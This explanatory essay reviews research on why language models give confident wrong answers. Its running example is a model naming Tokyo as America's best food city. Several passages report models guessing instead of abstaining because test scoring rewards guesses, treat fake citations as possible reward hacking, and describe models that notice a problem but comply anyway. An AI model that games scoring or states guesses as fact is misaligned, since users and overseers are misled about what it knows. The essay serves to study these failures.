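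Li and colleagues ran a much more precise experiment on the car wash question. They used seven models whose probabilities anyone can inspect, four of them versions of Qwen3, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" without letting the models reason first. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the models had applied the condition as a rule, distance would have made no difference, because the car always has to be at the car wash. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. In every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount across distances.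 The six failing models switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

That shift divided the odds of walking by about 7 in the least affected model and by about 24,000 in the most affected. So the prompt does change the relative odds of the two answers, contrary to the theorem's assumption. But the condition's effect was added to the other influences on the answer, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. This fits the additive account of recall.

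The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, but this doesn't show that it understood the point, because its curve had the same shape as the others. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to make it answer "drive".

A right answer doesn't show that a model applied the condition, because the model may lean towards driving anyway. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which removes the hidden condition and reverses the sensible answer. All ten models they tested in July 2026 made more errors by applying the removed condition than by missing a condition that was present. The models applied the removed condition on 12 to 39 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for human raters.

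Even so, the strongest models did well. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose correctly 99 percent of the time when the condition applied and 88 percent when it didn't, slightly better than the raters overall. Questions like the car wash one remained the weak spot. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

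### How avoidable is the error?

A strong association doesn't always override the stated condition, since some models have low error rates. Thinking often helps. It cut Claude's error rate on the scientists from 24 to 6 percent and DeepSeek's from 37 to 11 percent, though it barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

The prompt can make an even bigger difference. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times in each of several set-ups. With the bare question, the model never gave the correct answer, "drive". When Jo told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85 percent of the time. When Jo instead gave it facts about the user's car and where it was parked, it was right 30 percent of the time.

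A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on its own, but only 0 to 30 percent of the time inside a longer prompt like those companies use in their products.

Li and colleagues are sceptical of such fixes, because a prompt can raise the score by making a model answer "drive" more often overall. They tried three prompts on four models with their paired questions, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. In the follow-up study, though, all 100 answers also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so a general leaning towards "drive" probably doesn't explain that result.

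A model can also mention the problem and still go along with the request. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They surrounded the impossible part with numbers that could prompt a calculation. GLM-5.1, one of the twelve models, mentioned the problem but went along with the request on 44 percent of the questions, and properly refused on only 27 percent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap on 55 percent.

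Those figures are a poor guide to everyday use, since Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that had made a strong model fail. They also report that models can often state the relevant common sense once the distracting task is removed, and infer that the knowledge was present but suppressed. But they tested this on answers in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so the result is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that a model can notice a condition without obeying it, so a chatbot could write that Tokyo is in Japan and still recommend it.

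### What strong associations do to a model

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled what their models learned, which none of the experiments above did. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. Each person had a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. The researchers linked surnames to attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. They could set the strength of the link anywhere from zero, where the surname had no bearing on the attribute, to one, where the surname always determined the attribute.

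They then trained the models to answer questions about people in their earlier training data and to say "I don't know" about anyone else. When surnames were more strongly linked to answers, the models answered more questions about unfamiliar people, whose surnames seemed to indicate the answer, and got fewer right about familiar people. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with a tenth as many. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from models refusing to answer about familiar people, so surnames overriding facts may not explain all of it.

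This experiment is valuable because all the training text was true. The surname was a useful clue, and a model that ignores useful clues is bad at predicting text. Wang and colleagues also prove that a much simpler kind of model, if it generalises well from such data, will be confident about cases it has never seen wherever the correlation is strong. A model that only memorised its examples would avoid this problem, but it would be nearly useless for anything new.

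The true strength of an association is unknown for real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the things in the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. As this share rose, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more often when asked ten times, even when they were wrong. For two smaller models, methods of detecting false answers did barely better than chance where the share was highest.

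This is only a correlation. Names that appear together often do belong together, so high confidence is frequently justified, and a Wikipedia count is only a rough measure of what the model learned. Still, it suggests that an error caused by a strong association won't look like a wild guess, because the model may repeat it every time.

The surname in this experiment is a clue, not a condition set by the user. The Tokyo case is closer to what Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question has several conditions, the model may neglect some in favor of others and combine separate facts into a false answer. The researchers found this in many models of different sizes and traced it partly to imbalance in the training data. Like Wang and colleagues, they stress that it happens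 even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) adds that the problem gets worse as the dominant knowledge becomes relatively more popular and as models get larger. It attributes this to models overgeneralising from the popular case. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the competing pathways inside models, mainly in the attention heads.

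The finding on size can be consistent with Wu and colleagues' report that models with better general reasoning resist their traps better, although the two seem to conflict. A larger model may learn the popular pattern more thoroughly, while its post-training and thinking give it more chances to check its answer. In that case, models that answer immediately would be most at risk.

### What would have to be true of Tokyo

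The Tokyo answer is an error of this kind only if three things are true: the model's weights store the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, the model associates "best food city" more strongly with Tokyo than with New York or New Orleans, and "in America" made American cities only slightly more likely when it should have ruled out every city abroad.

The first two are plausible for any current model, but the third is less so. The food question states its condition outright, whereas the car wash question doesn't say that the car must come along. Li and colleagues found that spelling out a hidden condition helped the models that tended to miss it. American magazines and websites also rank their own country's food cities all the time, so "best food city" and "in America" must have appeared together very often in training. Hu and colleagues expect a model to have learned how two phrases combine when that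 happens.

TrapQA also gives the model two options, one of them wrong. The user who asks about food cities doesn't mention Tokyo, so the association has to make the model both think of Tokyo and overlook the condition. On this evidence, I expect that models asked the question without options would rarely answer "Tokyo", and that those that did would mostly be weak models or ones that answer without thinking.

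If an override was the cause, the same model should also name Tokyo when the question leaves out "in America". It should name an American city when the user asks for the best barbecue city in America, because that request is much less strongly associated with Tokyo. And if the association made "Tokyo" the most probable answer, the model should usually give it again when the user repeats the question in a new conversation.

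## What in the training data can make a wrong answer likely?

If the model answered "Tokyo" because it strongly links the city with good food, it learned that link from its training data. Training text can make a wrong answer likely by repeating a falsehood or being out of date. Text in which every sentence is true can also do so, for example by seldom mentioning the right answer or by covering some places far more than others.

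### Rare facts

Models answer questions about rare facts less accurately. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this on models whose training text was public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did.

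One experiment gives good evidence that models are less accurate on rare facts partly because fewer training documents cover them, and not only because the questions are harder. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a large collection of web text and once on the same collection without the documents they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It also had 30 percent less text to learn from, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

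Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, did a similar study on newer models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software then checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

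quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

In the formula, *P* is the number of weights in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For a model with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. The bigger model scores higher on both topics, but it still scores much lower on rural school dropout, the rarer topic, than on climate change.

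The formula accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in scores. Smith and colleagues couldn't see the training text, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in. They didn't vary that number experimentally. A low score on a rare topic also doesn't prove that the model lacks the facts, given the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

The smallest models filled the gaps with common titles and names. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

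"Tokyo" might be a filler of this kind, since the name is common in writing about food. But a model produces a filler only when it has learned no better answer, and American food cities are not a rare topic.

### Repeated falsehoods

TruthfulQA, a test published in 2022, showed that models repeat falsehoods common among people. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the problem under controlled conditions by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

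Krestnikov measured the models' preference for correct solutions in two ways. Pair accuracy is how often a model rates the correct solution above one wrong solution. The other, which I'll call the share, is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error-making program could have produced.

Pair accuracy and share can differ a lot. Suppose a model merely copies the frequencies in its training text and can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent. Its pair accuracy is perfect, because 50 is more than 5, but its share is only 50 percent, which shows no preference for the truth.

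| Weights | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

All four models strongly preferred correct solutions to random errors when measured by pair accuracy, but only the largest preferred them when measured by the share, and only modestly. The share is the better measure here because spreading probability over many errors can't inflate it. The figures below 50 percent don't show a preference for falsehood, because the smallest models gave much of their probability to errors that had never appeared in training. The solutions that followed the false rule were also slightly shorter, which makes a text more probable.

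With a single false rule, no model with up to 3 billion weights preferred the correct solutions. Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem. With that rule, the correct solution got 55.6 percent in the 86-million-weight model, and nobody has explained why.

When a falsehood is consistent, models tend to prefer whichever version appears more often in the training text. They preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when false solutions made up 60 percent of the training text, and in 90 percent of pairs when false solutions made up 80 percent. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

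Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by fixed substitutions that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the true version 46 to 49 percent of the time, which is about chance. So even in ordinary prose, training to predict text didn't favour the truth over an equally common and consistent falsehood.

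These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about chatbots. Still, the results suggest that a model is worse at filtering out a popular myth than unrelated mistakes. That doesn't help explain the answer "Tokyo", because hardly anyone believes Tokyo is in America.

### Outdated facts

When a fact changes, the old articles stay in the training text, so the old version may appear far more often than the new one, even if the model was trained after the change.

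Suppose a company moves its headquarters from Chicago to Dallas, and 900 articles in the training text give the old location while 100 give the new one. A model that answered in proportion to these frequencies would say "Chicago" nine times out of ten, even though all 900 articles were correct when they were published.

Krestnikov's results on frequency make it plausible that outdated facts in the training data lead to wrong answers, since an outdated fact is also a consistent answer that competes with the right one. But the experiment used false arithmetic, and real articles contain dates and words such as "formerly" that can help a model tell old facts from new ones.

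Collecting more text of the same kind may not correct an imbalance in how often different facts appear. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that they covered the facts behind trivia questions in very similar proportions. The researchers didn't look at outdated facts separately, but old articles probably outnumber new ones in most collections.

Food rankings do change, but an outdated ranking of American cities would still lead a model to name an American city, not Tokyo.

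### Uneven coverage

Some countries, cities and languages have far more text about them than others. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models are more accurate on questions drawn from English articles, or on knowledge that has spread into English. Those questions may also be easier, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the language.

Coverage can also affect which answer a model gives to a question of taste. The comparison of American cities that placed Philadelphia fifth for pizza comes from *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. In each question they named two places and asked which was better in some respect, and the model had to reply with one name. The 311 kinds of comparison covered countries, states, neighbourhoods and 91 American cities with more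 than 250,000 people.

The researchers asked about every pair of places twice, once in each order, because the model sometimes favoured whichever place came first. A place gained a point if it won both times and lost a point if it lost both times. A split result left both scores unchanged. For 91 cities, this takes 8,190 questions per comparison.

The food results look much like the cities' reputations. Philadelphia came first for sandwiches (Philadelphia Today, *New Analysis Reveals How ChatGPT Views Philadelphia, Its People*, 2026). San Antonio did well for spices and flavours (Axios, *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio*, 2026), while San Diego did badly for affordable high-quality food (Axios, *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego*, 2026).

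Kerche and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model ranks one city above another. If one city appears alongside "beautiful skyline" ten times as often as another, the model will tend to rank it higher for beauty. They also think that models substitute things people can count, such as Michelin stars, for qualities that are hard to measure. Ranking by Michelin stars would put Tokyo first. These explanations are interpretations of the rankings, and the researchers didn't test them or have access to the training text.

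One of the model's replies is closer to the Tokyo error than any of the city rankings. Asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi, the model answered "Japan", which wasn't an option but is the country most strongly linked to sushi. Kerche and colleagues mention the reply in passing, as an example of an unusable answer, and don't say how often this happened. The model may have been rejecting both options, since it had no room to explain. Even so, the reply shows that a model can give a famous answer that isn't among the user's options.

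Models also seem to favour Japan more generally. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no place, such as what people eat for a daily meal. They asked eight models, in 24 languages, to choose a place and answer briefly, then had another model identify the countries in the answers.

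Across all languages combined, the models mostly chose countries where the question's language is official. But in response to 10,560 questions in English, they mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States only 2,028 times. Among countries where the question's language is not official, Japan was one of the two most frequently mentioned in food and every other subject except politics and history.

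This preference became much stronger during post-training, which follows pretraining on a huge body of web text. The researchers compared 12 models before and after post-training, using only English questions, and scored how evenly each model's answers were spread over countries. The score fell in 11 of the 12. For the OLMo models, whose developers also release the intermediate versions, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. In OLMo-2-7B, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at this stage, then barely moved.

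The relevant training data may therefore include a fairly small set of example answers as well as web text. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't examine those answers, so it isn't known whether the answers mention Japan unusually often. Learning to write like an assistant may also change which countries a model picks, even if the examples don't favor any country.

Other studies find that models' preferences depend on the task. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), models asked to write about a successful country picked an Asian one 57 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people. But when asked to name Olympic swimmers, people named more Asian ones than any model did. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports that when a question leaves out the country, models often assume the United States if the topic is government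 or infrastructure, but much less often if it is leisure or culture.

A preference for Japan would make "Tokyo" a natural answer to "What is the best food city?", but the user in the example asked about America. In these studies, only the single reply about sushi shows the preference persisting when the question names another country.

### How true sentences could produce a false answer

Much of the praise for Tokyo's food comes from American writers. When *Food & Wine* ranked Tokyo first among international cities, articles about the list could truthfully say that an American magazine had named Tokyo the best city for food. That sentence contains "American", "best", "food" and "Tokyo", but "American" describes the magazine, not the city.

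Words that often appear together in the training text could mislead a model. Suppose 100 passages contain both "best food city" and "America" or "American". In 70, the city is American. In the other 30, the city is Tokyo, and "American" describes a magazine, a chef or a tourist. Asked for the best food city in America, a model that relied only on which words appear together would give "Tokyo" a probability of 30 percent, while a model that had learned the difference between "in America" and "an American magazine" would give it a probability near zero.

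Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, but when they read a sample of these documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. Their method would count an article about the *Food & Wine* list as linking Tokyo with the United States, although the article doesn't say that Tokyo is in the United States.

Fact-checking the training text would not prevent this kind of error, because the text would contain no false sentence to remove. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, surnames led models trained only on true descriptions to make errors.

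Current models can usually distinguish a city from the magazine that praises it, so these sentences alone would probably not be enough. They could strengthen a preference for "Tokyo" that already comes from the city's fame, its Michelin stars and the example answers used in fine-tuning. The many articles on the best food cities in America would weaken that preference.

Nobody has shown that any of this happened in the Tokyo example. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the passages that connect Tokyo, food and America, much as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and see whether it became less likely to answer "Tokyo". That would require the model's training data, and nobody has identified the model.

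## Why does a model answer when it could say it does not know?

When gaps in its training data leave a chatbot without a fact, it could reply "I don't know", but often it doesn't. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

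*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the best-known theory of such guesses. An earlier version appeared in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from OpenAI. According to the theory, pretraining produces a model that must get some facts wrong, even if everything it read was true. Companies then judge their models by tests that reward guessing, so later training doesn't remove the errors.

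### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a pretrained model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing valid statements.

Half the statements in the judging test are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is:

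error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, so the first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text they make up. δ is a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its training penalty just by scaling those probabilities.

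The factor of 2 is there because valid statements are only half of the judging test. If a model rejects valid statements that make up 10 percent of the training text, this adds only 5 percentage points to its misjudgement rate. But if the model is calibrated, it gives about 10 percent of its probability to statements it rejects. Nearly all of those are false, so it will write a falsehood about 10 percent of the time.

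The theorem is easy to check on a birthday that the model has never read. Leaving aside "I don't know", there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misjudgement rate is 50 percent. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

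### What facts seen once can reveal

Kalai and colleagues also estimate the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, by counting how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The model may well remember the birthdays it has read only once. The number of facts that appear once is useful for estimating how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the model's training data appear only once, about a fifth of the questions would be about people whose birthdays it has never read.

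The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, has more corrections:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that contain a fact found nowhere else, and |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If *s* is 20 percent, |*E*| is 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent for 100 million examples but less than 8 percent for one million. So "at least 20 percent" is an approximation for very large training sets.

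For this result, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that knowing one answer doesn't help with another. They expect real models to do worse where the text has errors or states facts in several ways. They also assume that the training text contains questions and answers like those the model will later face, which they admit is unrealistic.

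The theorem's most important assumption is calibration. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise abstains. The theorem does not apply to either program because both are useless at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable. Post-training can make a model abstain far more often than would be expected from its training text, and such a model is no longer calibrated in this sense.

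Simulations give the theory some support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied the amount of novelty in the training data, hallucination changed as the theory predicts. However, *Innovation* (2026) notes that a 2024 version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one also assumes something about how evenly probability is spread among those statements.

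Some errors need another explanation. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. Poor representation also affects letter counting. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. A model reads the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D.

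*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a rival explanation, in which a model makes errors even if it has read every fact it will be asked about. The model has limited memory and must tell a set of random facts from a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. If it accepts all the facts and a share ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1 percent of the falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits per fact, accepting 0.1 percent takes about 10, and the memory needed grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

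When a model has too little memory for all the facts, it scores best under the usual training penalty by giving every fact high confidence and some falsehoods the same high confidence. It would score worse by forgetting facts or being mildly unsure about everything. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs). If they are right, telling a model to answer only when confident would not prevent these errors, because its confidence in the falsehoods is as high as in the facts.

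### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when *p* is tiny. A model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 times, and it loses no points for the wrong guesses.

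OpenAI's paper looked at ten widely used tests, and nine of them gave no credit for declining to answer. This kind of scoring can make a model that guesses look better than one that declines more often. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined much more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still got slightly more questions right.

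The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. Suppose the examiner wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. (The September 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) The table shows the expected score for answering under four penalties, compared with abstaining, which always scores 0.

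| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Some tests have long penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. A newer suggestion is to tell the model the penalty, so that it can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this idea outside tests by stating the rewards and penalties in the prompt, without changing the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, deducts 4 points per error from products that answer from a collection of documents but doesn't tell them about the penalty, because it aims to measure how readily they abstain in the form in which they are sold.

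The argument is weakest in linking tests to behaviour, because a public test doesn't normally change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues reply that companies use test scores throughout development, for instance to choose training data and methods, so behaviour that raises scores tends to survive. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly states that changing how a test is scored affects training directly only where the test is also used as training material.

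### How often models guess

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA with default settings. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
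|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the safeguard, three of the four models almost always answered. The safeguard removed about two-thirds of their errors and a third of Claude's. But every model also gave fewer correct answers with it, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

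The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers. With a penalty of 1 per error, this instruction raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with no retraining. So some of the guessing depends on what the prompt says about the penalty for errors. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They still answered many questions that they were too likely to get wrong.

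AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, also distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions. In May 2026 the blog Live in the Future reported an accuracy of 57 percent and a "hallucination rate" of 86 percent for GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate is evidently the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, since the two figures add up to more than 100 percent and can't both be shares of all questions. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6 percent. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog claims about 1.5 because it divided 86 by 57, which are percentages of different totals. It puts the hallucination rate at 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures are second-hand and don't cover the newest models.

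Search can reduce errors, but it doesn't remove the reward for guessing. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess can still earn points on a test that gives none for abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search case law before they answer.

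These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot gets an everyday question wrong, because the tests mostly use obscure facts. The error rate on a question like "What is the capital of Peru?" would be close to zero. One SimpleQA question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and a question in another test of this kind asks which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

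### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Better grading can help only if something in the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that nothing does, because a transformer always has to produce a next token and so is always "guessing". In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. They recommend an external checker that compares each claim with a trusted set of facts and blocks the answer if a claim isn't among them. In their experiments, this prevented all false answers.

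A model can produce the tokens for "I don't know" just as it can produce those for a guess, so having to produce a token doesn't force it to guess. The checker's success shows that looking facts up works when someone has compiled them, but it doesn't show that training a model to abstain must fail.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also gives direct evidence that internal signals affect whether a model answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found a group of signals that is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, signals for a known name become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as "Michael Batkin", the default stays active and the model declines.

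The researchers then changed the signals without changing the question. When they activated the "known answer" signals, or suppressed the signals for an unknown name or for being unable to answer, the model quite consistently answered that Michael Batkin plays chess. As in the Dallas experiment, this is good evidence that the signals affect the answer.

The same error can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, that familiarity may still switch off the default, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. So Ackermann and Emanuilov are wrong that nothing inside a model can lead it to withhold an answer, but they have a point about reliability, because the signal responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model has the fact the question asks for. The evidence comes from one fairly small commercial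 model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) presents this kind of weakness as general. A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide when to abstain.

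Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the value was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that had a value of 0.71 and was wrong 25 percent of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. With a value of 0.85, a model still had to withhold about 28 percent, and the share withheld became small only at 0.95 or more.

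The most serious objection to treating guesses as mainly a matter of incentives is that a model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. Grading can change how confident a model must be before it answers, but if that confidence is unreliable, a stricter standard removes many right answers along with the wrong ones. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by 19 points but also cut its right answers by 10 points. Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt, so that users still get the probable answer, with a warning.

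According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, the AI specialist Wei Xing argues that companies have little reason to adopt the proposed grading, because it could greatly increase their costs and users might abandon a chatbot that keeps saying it isn't sure. He may be right that companies have little reason to change the incentives, but this doesn't count against the claim that incentives encourage guessing. His argument also adds users' preferences to those incentives.

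### What post-training adds

Post-training can make false answers more or less common. It has made models repeat popular misconceptions less often, and Anthropic credits it with much of Claude's readiness to decline to answer. But OpenAI's paper reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy less closely after this training than before.

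The same paper also cites a 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which found that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucinations at first but increased them later. This is likely because the examples train the model to state things that its weights don't yet hold, and it then does the same when answering other questions.

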